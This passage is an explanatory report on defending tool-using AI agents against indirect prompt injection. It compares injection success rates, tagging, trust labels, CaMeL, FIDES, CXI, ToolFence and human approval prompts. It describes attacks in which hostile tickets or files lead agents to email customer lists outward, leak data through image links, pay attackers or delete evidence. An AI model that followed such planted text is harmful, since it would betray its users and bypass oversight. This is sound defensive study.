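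In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed a broader scheme called the instruction hierarchy. It ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool response. They trained a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflict. For a web page with an injection, the training target was the answer the model would have given without the injection.

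More recently, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red, an automated agent that looks for ways to break OpenAI's models, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Shi and colleagues found that training on attacks could make Gemini harder to hijack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They add that training cannot show that a model is truly robust, because nobody can list every possible attack. They therefore want further defences at every layer of the application.

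The shop can't retrain a closed model, but it can benefit from the provider's training only if its software returns the ticket in the place that the provider's format reserves for tool responses. If the software pastes the ticket into the employee's message, a model trained on a hierarchy may give the attacker's words the same rank as the employee's.

### How often current models still follow injections

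Model developers now publish injection rates, but they use different tests and count differently. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a public contest for indirect prompt injections and builds a benchmark from the successful entries. OpenAI tested Astra on 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives Anthropic's results for several models.

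| Model | Test | Measure | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own attacks | Average | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own attacks | Average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Any success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | Any success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Any success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | Any success in 15 attempts | 2.6% |
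| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | Any success in 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | Any success in 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1, released in September, its most robust model so far on the external benchmark. Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next version by November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Shi and colleagues cover Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

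The progress is large, but the figures for different companies aren't directly comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled on that benchmark, so its result may reflect those safeguards as well as the model's own resistance.

VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A developer using Opus 4.8 in another application should check which of these safeguards come with the model.

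The success rate also depends on the attacker. On average, 8.5% of sets of 15 attempts included at least one success. Single attempts must therefore have succeeded at least 0.57% of the time, because 15 attempts can be at most 15 times as likely to succeed as one. That minimum is almost three times the rate for OpenAI's own attacks. One plausible reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test.

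If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of those the agent might meet, seeing no failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such rates are not the probability of a breach in a real product. Most people who write to a shop are not attackers, and most attackers are less skilled than Gray Swan's contestants. But a determined attacker can send many tickets. If each ticket had a 0.21% chance of working, independently of the others, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 330 tickets. For goal (a), one success may be enough to lose the whole customer list, so the shop still needs a gate on outgoing mail.

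The harms in Gray Swan's test are data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. As with AgentDojo, a low rate of these harms is weak evidence about goal (b).

### Tagging only some fields

Customers cannot write in the ticket's number, status or date, so the software can leave those fields alone and mark only the body:

```json
{
  "id": 4821,
  "status": "open",
  "opened": "2026-03-03",
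  "body": "The^kettle^arrived^broken.^Can^I^have^a^refund?"
}
```

This keeps the structured fields easy to read and makes the tag more informative, because it appears only on text that an outsider wrote. But the developer has to find all of that text, and a customer's name, a subject line or an attachment's filename can also hold an instruction. In their tests on emails, Shi and colleagues marked the sender and subject as well as the body. If the shop marked only the body, the model might treat an unmarked subject line as more trustworthy than if there were no tags.

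The software should validate the response before marking it, because the markers would make some fields fail the schema. It also has to remove the markers if the model copies marked text into a tool call. Otherwise a customer could receive an email with a symbol between every word, or the agent could look for a file under a name that doesn't exist. Hines and colleagues measured how well models read marked text, but not how accurately agents copy long values out of it. They also warn that datamarking may not work on some inputs, such as code, and suggest encoding those instead.

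Delimiters add a few tokens per field. Datamarking can add about one per word, because tokenizers usually join a space to the word after it but may give a symbol its own token. A 300-word ticket could therefore grow by up to about 300 tokens. An agent that reads 20 long documents in one task would have many more extra tokens to process, since it may process all the documents again at each step. Base64 makes text a third longer in characters, and probably more than that in tokens, because the encoded text contains few familiar words. Applying these methods only to the free text adds fewer tokens, but the reduction is small when free text makes up most of the response.

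### Summaries that lose the tag

Suppose the assistant summarises a hostile ticket and saves the summary as an internal note. When another employee later asks about the same customer, the ticket tool returns the note with the assistant as its author. The software tags text from customers but not notes from the shop's own systems, so if the summary repeated the attacker's demand, the model reads that demand without the untrusted tag, as though a colleague had written it.

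The model wrote new text, and the original tags did not carry over to it. The same can happen when an agent passes a summary to another agent or saves it to memory for later tasks. Asking the model to copy the tags into its summaries is unreliable because the attacker's text may have influenced the summary.

Some models will follow instructions that other agents appear to have left. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in a simulated environment with a message board, where messages urged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, although its average rate on OpenAI's indirect injections was only 3.77%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use.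 Still, a model that usually resists injections in one kind of text may often follow them in another.

To avoid losing the tag, the software can tag everything the model writes after it reads tagged text. This is safe, but if an assistant handled tickets all day in one session, all its notes would soon be tagged, and the tag would no longer distinguish untrusted notes from the rest. Starting a new session for each ticket limits the spread to notes about that ticket. The software can also pass on checked values, such as the category "refund", without a tag, since they contain no free text.

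For the remaining summaries, the software can keep its own record that a note came from a customer's ticket. An attacker cannot remove that record by rewording the ticket, and the software can check the record when the assistant next proposes to send an email.

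## Which tool calls can software block by rule?

Even if hostile text gets past cleaning, schema validation and tags, a tool-call gate can still check the calls the model proposes. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that this is easier than detecting hostile text. Attackers can disguise an instruction in many ways, but software can check whether a payment exceeds a limit regardless of how the instruction was worded.

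Software can block tool calls by rule only because the calls are structured. If the agent proposed its actions in prose, another model would have to interpret them, and an attacker could try to fool that model too.

### Tool lists and tiers

The simplest gate is a list of the tools a task may use. To summarise a ticket and email the customer the refund policy, the shop's assistant needs the ticket tool, the wiki search and the mail tool. The gate blocks any other call, such as a payment.

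A developer can write the list for each kind of task, or a model can choose the tools based on the user's request before it reads any outside text. AgentDojo includes the second method as a defence called the tool filter. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) reports 20 successful attacks against GPT-4o with the filter, compared with 152 against the undefended agent. But the model can leave out a tool that the task needs. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), the filter reduced attack success against Qwen3-max from 21.2% to 1.5% and benign utility from 66.3% to 48.3%.

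The gate can also sort calls into tiers by how much harm they could do. The shop might use these:

| Tier | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open a ticket, search the wiki | Run |
| Draft | Save a reply without sending it | Run |
| Send | Email a customer | Run if the employee asked for an email |
| Pay | Issue a refund | Run if the employee asked for it and the amount is under a limit |

*CapLite* shows that software can do some of the work of separating tools that read from tools that write. Its system looks at the first verb in a tool's name and description, treats "get" or "search" as reading and "send" or "pay" as writing, and refuses any tool it cannot classify. It correctly classified all 74 AgentDojo tools.

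A tool call that only reads can still leak private data. When an agent fetches a web page, the site's owner sees the requested address, which can contain that data. The system in *CapLite* therefore checks the destination of a read as strictly as the recipient of an email. In tests, undefended small models fetched an attacker's address in 85 of 168 attempts, and the system blocked all 168.

Suppose a ticket persuades the assistant to email the customer list to an outside address, as in goal (a). The ticket tool can read the list, and reading is in the lowest tier. The mail tool is on the task's list, and the employee asked for an email. The call passes both checks because neither covers the recipient. Li and colleagues call this within-tool hijacking.

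Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) make the same point about credentials in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The agent is a confused deputy because a valid credential shows that it may use the mail system, but not that anyone authorised this particular email.

### Checking the arguments

The next step is to set rules for the arguments. O'Reilly gives the example of a purchasing agent that may approve invoices only from registered vendors and only up to $50,000, with a person's approval required above $10,000. The gate would reject a $1.2 million invoice, however convincing the text that led the model to propose approving it. The article adds that the software should check the amount against the company's own records, not against the email requesting payment.

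The shop could allow mail only to addresses in its customer database. That would block mail to outside addresses, but an attacker can become a customer by buying something. A tighter rule would allow mail only to the customer who opened the ticket. That suits this task, but it would wrongly block the email if an employee asked the assistant to forward a complaint to a supplier.

The right value for an argument depends on the request. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. Hostile text elsewhere leads the model to propose the same payment to a different account. The tool and amount are the same and both accounts exist, so the gate can distinguish the two calls only if it has a record of where each account number came from.

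### Labels that travel with the data

The gate gets this information from enforced trust labels, which the software keeps outside the prompt. Most systems use two kinds, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When a program combines data x and y, the result gets a label at least as restrictive as both:

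- integrity: the result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted
- readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

In the shop, the labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | Trusted | Anyone |
| Body of the ticket | Untrusted | Staff and the customer who wrote it |
| Customer list | Trusted | Staff |
| Reply that quotes the ticket and the policy | Untrusted | Staff and that customer |
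| Email that combines the ticket and the customer list | Untrusted | Staff |

The system by Costa and colleagues checks two policies before a tool call. A consequential call may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. A call may send information out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy limits the damage an injection can do, though it does not stop the injection from influencing the agent. For example, even a completely hijacked agent could not email the customer list to an outsider.

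Labels are harder to apply to a language model than to ordinary code. The software cannot tell which parts of the input affected the output, so it must label the output as if all of them did. Once the assistant has read an untrusted ticket, every call it proposes is labeled untrusted, and the gate blocks even the email the employee requested.

Costa and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-4o. The table shows benign utility, including that of their own system, FIDES:

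| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

### FIDES

FIDES recovers some of the lost utility by building on the Dual LLM pattern. In the shop it would work like this:

1. The ticket tool returns a ticket. FIDES shows the planning model the number, status and date, but stores the untrusted body in a variable and shows only the variable's name.
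2. The planning model asks a quarantined model to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable and labels it untrusted.
3. The planning model proposes to send the refund policy to the address in the customer's record. It has still read nothing untrusted, so the call is trusted.

The policy can also set different rules for different arguments. For example, it can require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message, which would let the assistant send the summary to the employee's manager.

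Like type-directed privilege separation, FIDES can pass a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model to the planning model. It records the data type in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few AgentDojo tasks need it.

Even with the policies off, FIDES stopped most attacks by hiding the hostile text from the planning model. The 21 that succeeded did so because the model could open a variable and read the text. With the policies on, three attacks still counted as successful under AgentDojo's scoring, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none was a real breach.

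This security lowered benign utility, which averaged 50% over the four environments with FIDES, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without policies. Some of the loss was deliberate, since many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. GPT-4o also lost some utility by confusing variable names. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, so newer models would probably lose less.

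Labelling was also easy in the experiment, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A developer has no list of attacks to work from, and an attack through a field they wrongly trusted would pass both policies.

### CaMeL and what it costs

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further than FIDES. The planning model writes a whole program from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, and an interpreter runs it. Hostile text can change the value of a variable but cannot add a line to the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy function that allows or denies the call.

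Fixing the program in advance provides much of the protection. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted the 144 attacked cases in AgentDojo's banking environment and found that 97 require a tool call that the program for the user's task would never contain. For example, an attack might try to steal money from a user who only wants a list of recent transactions. Labels matter mainly in the other 47 cases, so a perfect score on this benchmark is weaker evidence that labels work than it appears to be.

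Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL. With its policies on, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed 18 of 48 banking runs, or 37.5%, about half as many as with the policies off. They report a similar drop for TypeGuard, a separate label-based system, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them.

Other reruns had similar results. Li and colleagues measured a benign utility of 43.1% for CaMeL with Qwen3-max, compared with 66.3% for the undefended agent. Tasks took 82 seconds on average instead of 6, because the model often had to rewrite a faulty program. In the *CapLite* tests, one small model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs.

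The developer must also describe the format of every tool response in advance, because the program has to process responses before the model has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, had to add these descriptions to two benchmarks and calls this a modest, one-time job.

Even careful label tracking can miss leaks. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a flag to true and clears it only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret if the program clears it. If the balance is high, that step never runs, so the flag stays public and an email that depends on it reveals that the balance is high.

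They built their own interpreter to close such gaps and wrote a computer-checked proof that labels always spread as they should. Their agent can also endorse an untrusted value, which means its program explicitly marks the value as trusted. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The proof does not cover whether the developer chose the right labels or whether the agent should have endorsed a value.

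### Context-to-Execution Integrity

CXI, the system in Santos-Grueiro's *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), lets the model read untrusted text and focuses on the moment before a call runs. It is meant to prevent what Santos-Grueiro calls authority laundering, in which a value that should only be evidence is used to choose or approve an action. For instance, a coding agent may use a log from a failed software test to decide which file to open, but it should not be able to treat the log as proof that somebody has approved a change.

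The developer first classifies every field of every tool that can have an outside effect. The main classes are:

| Class | Example | What may go in it |
|---|---|---|
| Protected field | The recipient of an email | A trusted value, or a typed release for that field |
| Opaque data | A customer's words quoted in an internal note | Any text, which stays untrusted when another tool or agent reads it |
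| Effect-bearing payload | A code change or a database command | Content whose exact effect the software has authorised |

A typed release lets one narrow fact cross from untrusted text into a protected field. Suppose the ticket mentions order 7730. The model can propose that number, but ordinary code checks that the order exists and belongs to this customer, and then releases it for the "order" field of the lookup tool. The release is not valid for any other field, so the same number cannot become a refund amount. Santos-Grueiro writes the rule as

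W ↛ X unless W → D → X

where W is text an attacker can write, X is a protected field and D is a release authorised for that field.

CXI tracks both where text came from and what influenced the model's choices. If text in a ticket leads the model to choose the payment tool, CXI treats that choice as untrusted, even though the tool's name comes from a trusted list.

A call can be wrong even when all its fields are right. Imagine a ticket that gets the assistant to send the refund policy to the correct customer fifty times. To prevent this, CXI requires separate authority for the call itself, covering how often, when and in what order the tool may run. The gate works in six steps:

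1. It converts the proposed call to a standard form and records it in a manifest.
2. It checks the origin and value of every protected field.
3. It works out the exact effect of any payload and compares it with the authorised effect.
4. It checks for a permission that covers this call.
5. It uses up the permission, so that the agent cannot repeat the call.
6. It runs the call.

All the checks refer to the same manifest. If anything changes after a check, such as the version of the code that a patch applies to, the gate blocks the call. It also blocks the call when a field has no class or a value has no record of its origin.

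Santos-Grueiro compared the gate with schema validation on 192 synthetic cases:

| Control | Agent used a malicious target | Legitimate actions admitted | Unauthorised execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Schema only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CXI | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The schema kept the agent away from malicious targets, but text that an attacker could write still filled protected fields in every case. The cases are synthetic, so the 100% rate does not estimate how often this happens in practice.

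In a smaller test, the full gate stopped all 20 attacks and allowed all six legitimate actions, while using only some of its parts stopped fewer attacks. Checking only the origins of arguments stopped 12. Checking fields without a record of call permissions stopped 10, and keeping that record without checking fields stopped 8.

CXI also ran in 400 live episodes in which agents worked on code repositories. No unauthorised field, effect or call got through. The outcomes were:

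| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 231 |
| Software could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| No authorisation for the proposed effect | 61 |
| Action authorised and run, but task not completed | 35 |

The agents completed 58% of the tasks. Only the 61 cases without authorisation are clearly refusals by the gate, though the parsing failures may be partly due to the strict format the gate requires.

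"Unauthorised" here means contrary to the policy, so the zero shows that the gate enforced its policies reliably, but not that the policies were right. Writing them takes considerable care. Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields for 24 kinds of action, and an audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious. The problems included payloads missing from the policy and opaque fields that were too broad.

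The gate must also cover every way the application can cause an outside effect. If a coding agent can run a script that sends email, a check on the mail tool will not stop that email. The O'Reilly article recommends running such code in a sandbox with limited network access.

### Three ways to avoid writing every policy by hand

A team whose application handles a few repeated tasks can write its own policies for tool calls. A general assistant receives requests that no developer foresaw, so its software has to work out which calls to allow for each request.

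Before the agent reads any outside text, ToolFence has a model write a set of permissions from only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions. Each permission names a tool, the kind of effect it may have and the number of times the agent may use it. It also states whether each argument's value must come from the request, must come from a particular tool's response, or is unrestricted. Ordinary code then checks every call against these permissions. If none covers a call, a separate model judges whether the user's request needs it and can issue a new permission, after which the code checks the arguments again.

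CapLite does not let a model write permissions. It requires consequential arguments to match values in the request, and it makes the planning model commit to all its write calls before the agent reads any tool response. This stops an attacker from adding a call later, but it also keeps the agent from adapting its plan. Dates and times are exempt from the matching rule, so hostile text could still change a payment's date.

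*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) relies on a model's judgement throughout. The system extracts the instructions from each message and scores from 0 to 1 how much each one contributes to the user's goals. If a proposed call scores zero against all of them, the system blocks it and tells the agent why. This can handle vague requests, but any score above zero lets a call through. An email containing the customer list might pass because the employee asked for an email.

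Each team tested its own system on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues used Qwen3-max and six kinds of attack, the *CapLite* researchers used 15 open models and one kind, and Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o and that same kind. Two of the teams also ran CaMeL:

| Defence | Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Utility under attack, undefended | Utility under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
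| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0.0% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| CaMeL | Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0.0% | 55.2% | 45.2% |
| CapLite | 15 open models | 16.7% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 29.0% |
| CaMeL | 15 open models | 16.7% | 0.1% | 50.2% | 27.2% |
| Task Shield | GPT-4o | 47.7% | 2.1% | 50.1% | 69.8% |

No attack succeeded against CapLite in 13,935 attacked runs. This follows from its design, since the benchmark's attackers want calls or recipients that the user never mentioned. Both main rules contributed. In a test with eight of the models, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the planning model could add calls after reading, and 106 succeeded without the final check on arguments.

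The defense cut the agent's benign utility by more than half, from 59.4% to 28.1%. The strict matching rule caused only some of this loss. Requests for the user to confirm a value, which the test counted as failures, made up 8–12% of the failed tasks. In 43% of the failed tasks, the initial plan had left out a necessary call. A more capable planning model might avoid many of those omissions.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

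The O'Reilly article says the gate must be ordinary code, because a second model judging whether an action looks dangerous has the same weakness as the first. Task Shield's judge reads tool responses, so an attacker can plant text in them to manipulate the judge as well as the agent. Text written to persuade a model has no effect on code that checks whether two account numbers match exactly.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on a benchmark that combines injections in tool responses with false entries in the agent's memory. They used Llama 3.3 70B:

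| Gate | Attack success | Utility under attack | Judgements per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| ToolFence, arguments unchecked | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| ToolFence, no new permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

The judge stopped nearly as many attacks as ToolFence but took twice as long. Most of ToolFence's security came from checking the arguments of tool calls. Letting a judge issue new permissions raised utility under attack by 8.5 percentage points and attack success by only 0.3. This supports using rules for the calls they cover and a judge for the rest.

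The judge looks weaker against attackers who spread their text over several records. On AgentLAB, a benchmark that automates such attacks, 29.4% of attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded with ToolFence, compared with 76.3% without it. Li and colleagues explain that such an attacker can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, so the judge grants too broad a permission.

Rules can also fail if a model writes them badly. *CapLite* tested three defences, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, in which code enforces a policy or plan that the agent's own model has written. Attacks succeeded against Progent on 14 of the 15 models, against IPIGuard on 13 and against DRIFT on 11, and the larger models did not write better policies. However, the largest had only 35 billion parameters, and ToolFence used a separate commercial model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write its policies. The results suggest that small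 models cannot be relied on to write sound rules, but they do not show whether the strongest current models can.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) offers a test that both rules and judges can use. Outside text may supply a detail for something the user has already authorised, but it may not authorise anything new. If a user says "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice", a search result can supply the report's file number, but it cannot add a second recipient. The paper's system, SARA, uses a model for part of this test. It kept attack success at or below 0.63% in the paper's four main experiments.

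### Links and images in the answer

An agent can leak data without calling a tool. Many applications display the model's answer as formatted text with working links and images. To show an image, the user's browser requests it from an address in the answer. If a hijacked model writes private data into that address, whoever runs the server there receives the data as soon as the answer is displayed. A link can leak data the same way, but only if somebody clicks it.

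The gate should therefore treat any address in the answer as a recipient. The shop's software could apply these rules:

- It shows images only from the shop's own server.
- It writes the links itself. The model names a wiki page, and the software inserts the address.
- It displays any other address as plain text that nobody can click.

Under the last rule, an employee could no longer click a genuine parcel-tracking link in a summary. A list of permitted domains would be more convenient, but somebody has to maintain it. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma reported a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that they named ForcedLeak. According to O'Reilly, an outsider could put instructions in a sales enquiry, and when an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted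 domains, but its registration had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars.

With confidentiality labels, the software could also refuse to put any part of a staff-only customer list in an address that leads outside the company. Costa and colleagues check only tool calls by default and treat the final answer as harmless, but they note that the software can apply the same policies to the answer. One of their policies already lets an agent that has read untrusted text post in Slack only if the message contains no web address.

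### What passes every check

An email with a false refund period, as in goal (b), passes the rules because the employee asked for an email, the recipient is correct and the text contains no secrets. The shop could reduce the risk by having the software copy the refund policy from the wiki instead of letting the model write it, but the email will still be wrong if the wiki page is wrong.

Summaries are harder to protect because there is no approved text to copy. Costa and colleagues describe an email whose instructions make the quarantined model return an empty summary. FIDES would still send it, since the user asked for a summary and named the recipient. A policy that required a trusted message would block the empty summary, but also every accurate summary of an outsider's email. CapLite leaves the final answer unprotected, and its 13,935 runs exclude the one AgentDojo attack that only tries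 to place a sentence in that answer.

Sometimes the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says. In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, an attacker had replaced a file's contents, and the user then told the agent to pay whatever the file specified. CaMeL's developers had already recorded a successful attack of this kind and excluded it from the threats they try to prevent. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* also excludes requests to follow a document unconditionally. When Garby and colleagues removed their agent's ability to endorse untrusted values, the attack failed, but so did legitimate requests of this kind.

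An attacker can also get a false value into the user's request itself. In one test by Li and colleagues, ToolFence allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. CapLite's matching rule would also accept the number, because it appears in the request. The software has no record of whether the landlord is real, so the only remaining check before the payment is to ask someone who might know.

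## When does asking a person to approve a tool call help?

An approval prompt pauses the agent before a tool call runs and asks a person to allow or refuse it. The person who gave the task knows what they meant, including details they never typed, and may not be fooled by hostile text that fooled the model. If the shop's assistant proposes to send the customer list to an outside address, as in goal (a), the employee who asked for a refund email should refuse. This works only if the prompt shows the recipient and the attachment, and the employee reads it.

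### The case for asking

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that automatic checks cannot replace the person. They reviewed 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026, and counted five kinds of control that depend on a person's choices or stated wishes:

| Control | What the person does | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
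| Scope limits | Chooses which files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | Allows or refuses actions as they come up | 5 | 15 |
| Written policy | Writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | Marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Only states the task, which software compares with the agent's actions | 5 | 0 |

They take the right-hand column as evidence that approval is more reliable than the automatic methods researchers prefer, but it shows only what companies have found practical to ship, and an approval prompt is easy to build. The zero for trust labels may also miss undisclosed tracking of where data came from, since Wang and colleagues relied on public documents and left out labels that users cannot see, such as those inside Salesforce's platform.

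Their other arguments do not depend on the count. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user would and wouldn't accept, and a better model cannot recover information that exists only in the user's head. This is a good reason to ask the user questions, but not necessarily about every call. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that software could check the request for ambiguities and ask about them before the agent starts.

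O'Reilly's concern is that an attacker can fool a judging model too, but a developer can reduce this problem by limiting what the judge reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool responses and the agent's own explanations, so text on a hostile web page cannot reach the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also cannot see where a tool call's arguments came from. If the user never named a particular job on a server, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Nor could it tell whether an attacker had planted an account number, which a person might recognise as wrong.

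### What people do with repeated prompts

The main objection to approval is that people get tired of it. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. These rates alone do not show that people are careless, because most requests are routine and a careful reviewer would accept them too.

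A better test is whether people refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

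The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed. Adding their judgement to the reviewer's would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and the commands did not come from an injection. Still, real users would have to be several times more careful than these testers to match the automatic reviewer.

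Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About half of those using the command-line version had written rules to let some commands through. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Automatic approval by the user contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that showed a command but not its effect contributed to 31.

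### Do people notice when an agent has been hijacked?

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people through a paid research platform and had them work with agents under attack. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and 39% worked in IT or another technical field. Each person did three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report and answering email.

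Every task included an attack. In the hiring task, hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking of the candidates. In the email task, the agent leaked private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. Five of the attacks were indirect prompt injections, and the rest exploited the agent's memory or a tool's description.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, they asked whether the person had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing:

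| Warning | Everyone | Technical experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder with every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupts the task | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

With only the opening notice, 2.7% could also describe the attack correctly. The percentages are probably shares of tasks, not people, since Li and colleagues elsewhere report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack.

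The experts did slightly worse under every kind of warning. In one task, the agent recommended a malicious software package, and none of the experts noticed, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues think experts focus on whether the agent's work is good and assume the agent is working for them. The differences are small, so they are weak evidence that expertise makes people easier to fool, but they do suggest that a company should not rely on its engineers' expertise alone to catch these attacks.

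Interrupting people with alerts helped much more in some tasks than in others. The share who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% with the opening notice to 40% with alerts for cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues suggest that a strange sentence in a letter is easy to check, while working out whether an email is genuine takes more effort than most people will make in the middle of a task. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing alerts, apparently because they took the alerts as proof that the system was protecting them.

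The comparison between warnings has some problems. The paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The alerts appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real product would need a detector to trigger them, and the detector would raise some false alarms. Because every task contained an attack, the study could not measure how often the alerts would make people suspect an uncompromised agent.

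The study also did not test approval prompts directly. People worked with a hijacked agent and later answered a general question about it, which is harder than judging one proposed email with its recipient on the screen. The low rates therefore do not mean that people would approve 91% of hostile tool calls. They are better evidence about attacks like goal (b), in which the agent does what the user asked but the content is wrong. For example, a manipulated ranking of job candidates might never produce a tool call that needs approval.

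### Reducing the number of prompts

If people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, the obvious remedy is to ask less often. One way is to let the agent work freely in a sandbox that blocks access to most of the computer and the internet, and to ask for approval only when the agent needs to go outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that agents in the code editor Cursor stopped 40% less often with a sandbox. Neither figure measures security, and the two products probably required approval for different actions before sandboxing.

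A model can then review the requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how OpenAI does this in Codex, its coding agent. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions within the company:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 713 needed to leave it, and the reviewer approved them.
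- 7 needed to leave it, and the reviewer refused. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of these cases and asked the user in the other three.

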